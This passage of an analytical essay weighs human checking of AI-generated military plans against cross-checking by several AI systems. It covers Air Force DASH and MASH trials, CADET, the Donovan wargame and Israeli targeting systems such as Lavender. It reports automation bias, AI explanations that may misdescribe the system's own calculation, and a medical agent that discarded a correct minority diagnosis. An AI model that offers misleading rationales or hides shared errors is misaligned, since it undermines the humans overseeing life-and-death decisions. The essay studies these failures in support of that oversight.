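Even a viable plan may need more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the experiment as a sceptic and came to trust the AI tools more as she used them. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she still expected to improve on their plans. Improving a plan takes time on top of checking it, and the Air Force did not report how long either took.

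### How accuracy reduces the number of checks

More accurate plans reduce the number of checks if the staff works down a list and stops once it has found enough good plans, but not if it checks every plan. If a share *v* of the plans is viable and errors are independent, a staff that stops early needs on average 1/*v* checks to find one viable plan and 3/*v* to find three. The table applies these formulas to the published figures, assuming that the staff judges every plan it checks correctly.

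| Plans from | Share viable | Average checks to find one viable plan | Average checks to find three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff in DASH-3 | 48% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| One company in DASH-2, as tested | 70% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| The same company with the fix | 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Best tool in DASH-3 | 97% | 1.03 | 3.1 |

If checking a plan takes five minutes, a staff needs about 31 minutes of checking to find three viable plans among the human-written ones from DASH-3, and about 15 minutes among the best tool's. A staff that stops at three viable plans will therefore save time with any tool that writes faster than people and is at least as accurate. The break-even time applies only when the tool is less accurate than the staff.

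Suppose 80 per cent of a staff's plans are viable but only 40 per cent of the tool's, and both work at the speeds of DASH-2. To find three viable plans, the staff needs to write and check 3.75 on average, and the writing takes 1,200 seconds. The tool needs to produce 7.5, which takes six seconds. The staff then has 3.75 more plans to check, so the tool still saves time if each check takes less than about 318 seconds, even though its plans are half as likely to be viable.

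Software errors are often not independent, though. In DASH-2, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of a company's recommendations that were valid from 70 to over 90 per cent, so a single fault caused at least two-thirds of the invalid ones. If this tool's errors were independent, at least one of three plans would be viable 97 per cent of the time. If the same fault spoiled all three whenever it occurred, the figure would be only 70 per cent, and checking the next plan after finding one invalid would be a waste of time.

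Faults that recur across a tool's plans are easier to check for. An officer who discovers that a tool ignores cloud cover can look for that mistake first in every later plan, which takes much less time than a full check. A headquarters would benefit from keeping a list of such faults and passing it on at each shift change.

Under the rule for a single recommendation, a 3 per cent rate of bad plans could justify skipping checks on a minor resupply flight but not on an attack that puts hundreds of people at risk. The 97 per cent figure also comes from a particular set of planning problems that used prepared data, so a unit would need evidence from its own theatre before relying on it.

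### More tools and few new numbers in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's software proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them and a third's built the courses of action. Battle managers and Space Force personnel looked for flaws in the software's logic while its developers sat directly behind them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The volume and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week.

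Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking the week before, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. His figure apparently includes any checking his team did, so they can hardly have spent longer than that, on average, checking each one. This is one officer's estimate, however, and his team had also had a week's practice. He did not say how many of the finished taskings were correct.

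Linking the tools makes their output harder to check. If the first program omits a possible action, the second cannot match a weapon to it. The final plan may still look complete, so an officer who reviews only that plan could miss the omission. Briefly checking the list of actions before the software continues could help, although each added stop would slow planning somewhat.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the MASH data was still under way. He said early trends resembled the previous results, with much faster decisions, but he gave no figures for viability or checking.

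The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* mentions software that measured each trial in real time and let operators and companies compare runs with and without the tools. Such software might be able to record how long an officer spends on a plan before accepting it. The release includes no results for speed, viability or checking time.

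None of the official releases and press reports on these experiments, from 2025 or 2026, gives a separate time for checking a plan. The omission is surprising because the evaluators in DASH-3 had to examine plans to arrive at the figures of 97 and 48 per cent. The Air Force could have timed the evaluators to learn how long a thorough check takes, and the operators who decided which plans to use to learn how much checking people do under pressure.

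This number may matter more in future experiments. Ohlund said that the Air Force wants to give its staff ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Evaluators can settle whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but they may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. Checking that judgment could take much longer than two minutes.

### CADET, an older planning aid with a timed review

An older Army project did publish a figure for human review. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a planning aid whose development began in 1996. The user enters a commander's concept as a sketch and a list of tasks, typically 2 to 20. CADET then applies rules written by its developers to expand this into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies, likely enemy reactions and expected losses. This work normally takes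 a staff of three or four people two to eight hours. CADET took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the user then reviewed and edited the result.

The developers compared CADET's plans with plans that US Army officers had written for the same five scenarios during training exercises. Nine officers judged the plans in a blind test. According to *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015), they gave each plan one grade for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, both from 1 to 10. They also compared each plan with what they usually saw in the Army. The difference between CADET and the human staff was not statistically significant.

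Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, report that a CADET plan took under two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of human review and editing, compared with about 16 person-hours for a plan written by a staff. Even with the review, the user needed only about a fortieth of the staff's working time. The saving was this large because the staff took so long to write a plan. In DASH-2 the staff needed little more than five minutes to write each plan, so a 20-minute review of one AI plan would take longer than writing all three human plans.

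The test used only five scenarios and nine judges, so a moderate difference in quality could have gone unnoticed. The judges assessed the plans on paper, and nobody tested the plans against an opponent. The developers had also adjusted CADET's estimates of battle losses until they matched the expectations of experienced officers. This probably made the plans look more credible to other officers, whether or not it made the estimates more accurate.

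When CADET could not find a solution without committing the same resources twice, it marked the affected activity as questionable and carried on planning. This made its plans easier to review, because the reviewer could go straight to that activity and accept or correct it. Ground and colleagues list over-committed resources and support units placed out of range among the common errors of human planners. A program can test for both fairly easily if it keeps an exact account of units, distances and supplies.

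### The Donovan wargame

A language model that writes a plan as text may not keep such an account. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in a course for officers on the staffs of large Army headquarters. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. At first, the organisers discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier exercises, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

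Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. Even then, one of them deferred to the system and said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

This is an anecdote, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. They describe one team, had no comparison group and quote a single player. They argue strongly against handing military planning to autonomous AI systems, and a writer with another view might have chosen a different episode. Human staffs overcommit resources too, so the original flaw does not show that the team would have planned better without AI. OpenAI has since released much more capable models than GPT-4o.

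The player's remark is still a clear example of automation bias, because the machine's approval of the plan did not answer the evidence the team had found against it. The half hour does not measure how long a check would take, since the flaw emerged during play and not from a deliberate review. If the players had listed their ships, aircraft and supplies before opening Donovan, they could probably have compared the plan with the list in a few minutes. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI system, and to see models fail in training before using them in operations.

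Wilcox and Metcalf's second example shows less deference. On 1 July 2025, Army officers training as strategists used Donovan in an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first recommendation, so they evidently did not just accept it. But neither the officers nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models cannot reason beyond their data, but the evidence is weak because the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the officers missed it too. The instructor noticed because he had run the exercise with earlier classes and could compare their proposals with this one.

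## Plans that contradict a commander's training

Officers reviewing a plan judge it partly by how well it fits their training. This catches ordinary blunders, but it can also lead them to reject a sound plan for breaking the usual rules. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that the best advice from advanced AI will often look wrong for this reason, and that commanders will need grounds for trusting advice they don't understand. Hill holds a chair in management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command.

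### The case for advice that nobody understands

Hill and Blair expect AI systems that learn by playing against themselves in a simulator to surpass human judgment in some complex parts of war. Such systems can explore strategies that no human taught them and compare far more possibilities than a staff could.

They then argue that the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand why it works. Officers understand plans through familiar principles, historical parallels and clear chains of cause and effect, and a system optimised only for results need not use any of these. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he cut his army off from its supply lines and marched it between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and the city fell.

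In their view, asking the system to explain its recommendation will not help much, because it can produce a reassuring explanation that has little to do with the calculation behind its choice. Verifying that explanation is often impossible, and a headquarters at war has no time to try. A commander must therefore either act on advice that seems wrong or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who makes better use of AI.

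An explanation that misdescribes the system's calculation can still be useful, because it may contain claims about roads, fuel and enemy positions that a staff can check. If those claims are true and are enough to make the plan work, it does not matter how the system found the plan. But a bold plan probably depends on at least one claim that nobody can verify in time, such as "the enemy will not counterattack before Thursday". Sherman faced the same uncertainty, but he knew and trusted Grant.

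### Move 37 and move 79

Hill and Blair's main example from AI is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Google estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. About 100 moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

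AlphaGo also made real mistakes in the same match. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a diary of the match, reports that in the fourth game Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake but might have been creative. The diary left open which it was, even though everyone could see the whole board and knew that AlphaGo had won.

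A move's rarity also doesn't show whether it is good. Google gave Lee's move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37, and both became famous because they worked. Unusual moves that lose get much less attention, so famous surprises are a poor guide to how often surprising advice is good.

An experienced officer's surprise at a plan is still some evidence that the plan is flawed. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system's sound plans also look wrong to the officer. Suppose that 5 per cent of a system's plans are flawed, and that half of the flawed plans and a tenth of the sound ones look wrong. Out of 1,000 plans, 25 flawed ones and 95 sound ones will look wrong, so about 21 per cent of the plans that look wrong are flawed, four times the overall rate. If only one sound plan in fifty looked wrong, the figure would be 57 per cent. A headquarters can learn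 how often sound plans look wrong only by keeping records.

### When an expert's review does more harm than good

This example applies the expected-value rule for a single check to unusual plans. It assumes that reviewers reject 40 per cent of sound unusual plans instead of 10 per cent, and it keeps the other values of the first worked example (a check catches 80 per cent of errors, each error caught averts a loss of 100, and the loss is 2 for each check and 10 for each false rejection).

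| Share of unusual plans that are wrong | Loss the check averts | Cost of the check, including false rejections | Is the check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 | 2 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 | No |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 | 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 | Yes |

An expert's review of unusual plans is worthwhile if more than about 7 per cent of them are wrong. If unusual plans are wrong no more often than the rest, Hill and Blair are right that the review can do more harm than good. But if about 20 per cent of the plans that look wrong are flawed, as in the calculation above, the review is well worth doing even though it discards many good plans.

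Hill and Blair could reply that 10 is far too low a figure for the loss from rejecting a plan that would have won the campaign. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the review stops being worthwhile once the loss from a false rejection exceeds about 44. The disagreement is therefore about how often such plans fail and how much the good ones are worth, and nobody has measured either for war plans. To show with 95 per cent confidence that unusual plans fail less than 7 per cent of the time, a staff would need to see more than 40 of them succeed in a row. If about 12 per cent of all plans look unusual, as in the example with 1,000 plans, the staff would have to wait for roughly 350 plans.

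### The Carnegie workshop on Taiwan

Hill and Blair also warn that sceptical users slow decisions down. They say a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, found that leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis hesitated over AI recommendations and questioned the system's logic.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) offers less conclusive evidence. Technology and regional experts were asked to consider an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table.

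The workshop was a discussion of a hypothetical assistant, and the participants had no forces to command. Chivvis and Kavanagh report no decision times and no comparison with a group that had no AI. They conclude only that AI could slow decisions, partly because it produces more material for people to weigh and authenticate. The workshop is good evidence of what experts ask about an unfamiliar AI adviser, but it doesn't show how much time those questions would add.

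The questions were also sensible, because the experts had no record from which to judge how often the system was wrong. A staff could put most of them to a real system months before a crisis and would not need to repeat them for each recommendation. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on training so that people can use such tools when time is short.

The participants expected deference as well as hesitation. One compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might be reluctant to contradict it. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI adviser could challenge a group's assumptions, or could draw the group towards its own view if members trusted it too much.

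### Agreement in place of explanation

As a remedy, Hill and Blair propose what they call calibration by consensus, which compares recommendations from several independently developed AI systems. They take the idea from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. Commanders would likewise trust a recommendation when AI systems with different algorithms or training data produced compatible answers.

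If the systems disagree, a human investigates why. Hill and Blair call this calibration by disagreement and compare it to adjusting fire, in which gunners expect the first shells to miss and use the error to correct their aim. Both comparisons between systems would run at machine speed, so people would spend time only on the disagreements.

The proposal is attractive in practice because it needs neither a faithful explanation nor an expert who can recognise a brilliant plan. But the artillery check works under favourable conditions, since two crews calculating the firing data for one target are solving a known physical problem with one right answer. Even then, if an observer has reported the wrong location, both crews will get matching data for the wrong place. Two AI systems that read the same mistaken intelligence report could likewise agree on the same bad plan, even if their designs are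 very different.

"Within tolerance" also has no clear meaning for a plan. Two firing solutions differ by a measurable amount, but two plans may share a route and differ in timing, and a staff would have to decide whether that counts as agreement. Two quite different plans can also both be sound, so disagreement does not always mean a system is wrong.

### How much agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes. If two systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time on problems with one right answer, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their wrong answers match in a quarter of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer 0.25 per cent of the time.

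Now suppose that both are wrong in 6 per cent of cases, because the same problems are hard for both, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| Systems agree | 81.25% | 89.6% |
| Systems disagree, so a human looks | 18.75% | 10.4% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 4% |

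Agreement between the two systems still helps when they share errors, because it lowers the error rate from 10 per cent for either system alone to 4 per cent. But that is 13 times the rate a headquarters would expect if it assumed the errors were independent. In the first worked example, which had a lower rate of false rejections, a human check stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of about 3.7 per cent. Agreement could safely replace that check if the errors were independent, but with shared errors the rate would be slightly too high.

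Systems that share errors disagree less often, so they send fewer cases to a human, and a headquarters could easily mistake them for more reliable systems. Counting disagreements will not reveal the shared errors, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers on which the systems agree.

### Mistakes that separate systems share

Software engineers tested a similar idea decades ago by having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide. In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written separately to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program was right in more than 99 per cent of a million tests, but several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent,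 and in some cases eight failed together. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Large language models, which could write many of the plans at issue here, also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

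Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. The invented systems in the right-hand column of the table have almost exactly this correlation. However, with only two responses to choose from, two wrong models necessarily give the same wrong answer, whereas two models that recommend bad plans can recommend different ones.

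Models from different developers do not necessarily make different errors. Hossain and his co-authors found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from a single company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checking model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it checked. An army that buys its second system from a second contractor should therefore test how often the two fail together before it relies on their agreement.

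Adding many more systems helps less than their number suggests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate that correlations between pairs of models would suggest. That ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 30 estimates from different small models are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. A staff that averages several AI forecasts of enemy losses could therefore be much too confident in the result.

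Asking one system the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model difficult science questions. When at least 80 per cent of its attempts at a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

Game-playing programs like those that inspired Hill and Blair can share weaknesses too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained to exploit a Go program called KataGo. With no further training, this opponent also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the best human players almost never beat. These win rates are low, but an enemy in war would have a strong incentive to look for such weaknesses.

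Other evidence favours comparing models. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a system that learned from a few thousand labelled examples how much weight to give agreement among three small models, which made the answers more reliable. A military unit could do something similar for tasks such as labelling vehicles, where it can collect thousands of examples and later find out the correct labels, but it will not have thousands of war plans with known outcomes.

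### Good plans that only one system finds

Requiring systems to agree can also remove the unusual plan that Hill and Blair want to save. Suppose a problem has a brilliant solution and each of two systems independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. At least one will find it 36 per cent of the time, but both will find it only 4 per cent of the time. So in eight out of nine cases where the solution is found, only one system will have found it.

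Hill and Blair would send such a disagreement to a human. The plan would then go back to an officer whose training makes it look wrong, which is the problem the comparison was supposed to avoid. The officer would at least know that the case needed attention and could spend more time on it.

A majority vote among AI models can discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions with known answers. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In a medical case described in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), one of three AI agents gave the right diagnosis. The coordinating agent noted the disagreement but chose the other two agents' answer without looking at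 the image again.

However, agreement between two systems on an unusual plan can be strong evidence for it. There are many ways to write a bad plan, so two systems with unrelated errors would rarely produce the same one by chance. If both propose the same surprising manoeuvre, a commander has more reason to take it seriously than if both propose a standard one. The argument fails if a common source, such as a popular but mistaken article in their training data, led both systems to the idea.

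### War has no final score

AlphaGo could learn from hundreds of thousands of games against itself because Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and each game ends with a clear winner. In war, each side hides much of what it is doing, and the rules can change. People may also disagree about whether an operation succeeded, for example if it captured a town but brought a new country into the conflict. A system can play millions of simulated wars, but it learns what wins in the simulation, which may not work in a real war.

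In a reply to Hill and Blair, Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that today's generative models can produce truly new plans. They argue that these models learn from existing text and so have trouble with situations that have no precedent. Their evidence comes from the Donovan wargame and one other exercise, and it cannot show what later systems can do.

AI has since produced new results in some fields. Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Mathematicians can confirm that the method works, whether or not they would have thought of it. This counts against the claim that AI cannot be original, but it also shows that a surprising answer is much easier to accept when there is an exact test for it.

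Some planners have the opposite problem, because language models give them plans that are too conventional. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes using language models at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. The models produced orderly, balanced plans that were easy to defend but avoided the hard choice of what to put first. His team generated several competing versions and looked for where each one broke down. The commander eventually accepted that the headquarters had three separate roles that no single plan could combine neatly.

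This is one planner's account of one command, but it suggests another way to use several AI plans. Denzel's team used the differences between versions to find the decisions that only the commander could make, rather than counting how many versions agreed. This takes longer than an automatic vote but gives the staff a better understanding of the problem.

It is uncertain whether different models write similar plans. Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with a fixed answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models converge when they write freely. They found the evidence weaker than its proponents had said, but did not settle whether the claim is true.

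### Simulations, small trials and reversible steps

Staff can often check an unusual plan's fuel, routes and timings without judging whether the plan looks right. Reviewers who stick to checks like these are less likely to reject a sound plan just because it is strange. If this cut false rejections from 40 per cent back to 10 per cent, checking would be worthwhile even if only 5 per cent of unusual plans were wrong.

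An experiment on mathematics questions gives some support for running a test rather than seeking another opinion. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, compared ways of correcting a language model's majority answer on 150 competition questions. Running a program to work out the answer corrected more errors than it introduced. Consulting a second model had no clear advantage over using the more accurate of the two alone. These questions are fairly similar to a fuel calculation but not to a guess about an enemy general.

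Simulation can test some of those guesses. A staff might run the plan with an enemy who reacts after 6, 12 or 24 hours and see when it fails. If the plan works only when the enemy waits a full day, the commander knows which assumption to worry about. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that people will learn the wrong lessons from a simulation with poor data. Rerunning a plan in the simulator where the system developed it adds very little, since the plan may exploit a flaw in that simulator. A model that other people built on different assumptions would be a better test.

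A small trial tests a plan against the real world rather than against another calculation. Gunners do this when they adjust fire by comparing where a shell lands with where the target is. A commander might send one supply convoy along an unusual route before committing a brigade to it. Suppose 20 per cent of such plans are flawed, and sound plans pass the trial 90 per cent of the time while flawed ones pass 50 per cent of the time. One success lowers the chance that the plan is flawed to about 12 per cent, and a second, independent success lowers it to about 7 per cent.

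A small trial may also warn the enemy, which would take away much of the value of a surprise attack. Its result may not hold at full scale, since a route that is safe for one convoy may be deadly for a hundred vehicles that take hours to pass. Small trials therefore suit logistics and reconnaissance better than a single decisive attack.

If no trial is possible, a commander can sometimes begin with steps that are easy to undo, such as moving reserves to where they could support either the unusual plan or a conventional one. This limits the loss if the plan is bad, though it does not make the plan more likely to be sound. In the example with a 20 per cent error rate, the expert's review stops being worthwhile once the loss it could avert falls from 100 to below about 33. The commander can then start moving without waiting for the experts to agree, as long as somebody decides in advance what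 would make the force turn back. Grant was less able to do this in his march on Vicksburg, because an army that has cut its own supply lines cannot easily return.

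## Israeli targeting systems: reports of quick approval and an experiment with soldiers

Hill and Blair worry that commanders will reject sound advice because it looks strange. Critics of the Israeli military's conduct in Gaza worry instead that officers accepted thousands of routine recommendations with little scrutiny. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they approved targets proposed by software in as little as 20 seconds. The military disputes this account. An experiment with Israeli personnel found that they were more reluctant to approve a strike when software recommended it than when a human analyst did.

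### From a score to a strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests objects to attack. According to an explanation that the Israeli military published in June 2024, summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the system combines intelligence and directs analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups. An analyst must then investigate the suggestion independently, and an authorised officer must approve it. Tal Mimran, a specialist in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in the deliberations that follow, in which a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of the attack. According to RUSI, military lawyers must also sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day.

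In *‘Lavender’*, an article for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system for targeting people. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. The characteristics reportedly included membership of certain WhatsApp groups, frequent changes of address and contact with known targets. The data behind the system included some civil defence workers, so it may have learned to treat rescue workers' habits as signs of militancy.

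The military describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it does not make them a lawful target. An Israeli officer named Yoav had described more ambitious software when he discussed the 2021 fighting in Gaza. Fox News reported that it started with known groups, identified their members' close contacts, ranked the results and applied thresholds, and that intelligence officers' feedback then improved the algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, since he may have been describing a different tool and a database can also hold scores. The important question is whether officers checked the evidence behind a high score or relied on the score alone.

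Whoever sets the threshold decides how long the list is and, indirectly, how many errors it contains. Suppose 10,000 people have very high scores and the system has wrongly marked 3 per cent of them. Commanders then lower the threshold to add 27,000 names, and 10 per cent of the combined list is wrong. About 13 per cent of the added names are therefore wrong, roughly four times the rate among the first 10,000. A reviewer who spends equal time on every name will spend too little on those near the threshold.

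### Twenty seconds and the military's reply

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was male. Fortune noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims.

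A check like that catches only the mistake of marking a woman. If, hypothetically, women made up a fifth of the people wrongly marked, it would catch at most a fifth of the errors. It would miss a man wrongly marked after borrowing a militant's phone.

The sources also described an internal assessment in which about one in ten identifications was wrong. Nobody has independently audited that figure, and *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* calls the corresponding 90 per cent accuracy an unvalidated claim with no specified denominator. The figure more plausibly means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, or 3,700 out of 37,000, than that Lavender wrongly marked one in ten of the civilians it scored. In a population of about 2.3 million, that second error rate would have put more than 200,000 names on the list. The figure does not measure how many militants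 the system missed.

Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. It denied that its tools select targets for attack autonomously and said, "They do not generate orders for strikes." This does not answer the officers' claim that people approved targets but hardly checked them. The June 2024 explanation answers that claim more directly because it requires an independent investigation, which an officer could hardly complete in 20 seconds. If both accounts are accurate, some officers did not follow the procedure.

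The accounts may also describe different steps or different units. Mimran was talking about the Gospel, and one team could deliberate at length over a building while another office approved hundreds of names. The officer who spoke of 20 seconds was describing his own stage of the process, and other stages may have come before or after it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza*, reports only that officers sometimes deferred to the programs.

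More approvals would not necessarily have caught a wrong identification. A lawyer assessing whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm may assume that the target is a Hamas member. The Patriot crew had a similar problem in 2003 because their second interrogation of the Tornado relied on information that the system had already used.

### The arithmetic of 37,000 reviews

Completing 37,000 reviews takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. The table shows how long a team would need if its members did only reviews for eight hours a day.

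| Time per person on the list | Total staff time | Team of 20 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 1.3 days | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | 39 days | 8 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 231 days | 46 days |

These totals show that a large army could have managed ten-minute reviews. A hundred reviewers could have finished the whole list in under two weeks, although finding a hundred people with the right training would have been harder. The totals do not estimate how long the Israeli military spent, because 37,000 is the reported number of people marked, and the number reviewed or attacked may have been much smaller.

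In the fuller quotation given by Roth in *AI weapons systems are already here*, the officer said he handled "dozens of them every day". Three dozen reviews would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each, or six hours at ten minutes each, which is a demanding but possible day's work. He may have had many other duties, but the number of names alone does not explain why each got so little time.

A ten-minute review of each name would probably have been worthwhile under the expected-value rule for a single check. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong and the review caught half of those errors, staff would have spent about three hours and 20 minutes for each wrongly marked person they found. That time could have saved the person's life and often the lives of a family, because, according to Roth, a separate system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspects to their homes. The calculation leaves out militants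 whom reviewers would have cleared by mistake and the harm done by delay, which would be serious for a man about to fire a rocket but much smaller for a junior member asleep at home.

A more accurate system can still make more mistakes if it greatly increases the number of targets. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) reports that two researchers at the Open University of Israel calculated that if AI cuts the error rate by 90 per cent but the number of targets and attacks grows 300-fold, there will be 30 times as many misidentifications. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 300, for example from 10 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

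A 300-fold increase in target production is not an absurd assumption. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. Sustained for a year, that rate would be 730 times the old one. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cautions that these figures count nominated targets, and that strikes did not necessarily rise in proportion. Reviewing 100 targets for ten minutes each would take about 17 staff-hours a day, so careful checking could have been feasible at that pace too.

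Targeting software could enormously increase destruction even if review were perfect and no target were misidentified. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises this argument, which he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and armies have often held back, sometimes because they could not find or strike everything the law allowed. Software that finds 50 lawful targets a day removes much of that practical limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether an army in such a bitter war would have destroyed much less without the software.

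### Two experiments with 2,015 personnel

Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, also ran the experiment mentioned above, with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of Haifa. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the study online in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*. An early outline of the project, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether soldiers would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human assessments because they worried about AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

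The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in real targeting. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read simulated strike scenarios in which the intelligence came from either AI or human analysts and the expected harm to civilians was high or low.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky writes that it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target, but the published abstract says only that explanations reduced the aversion to AI. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

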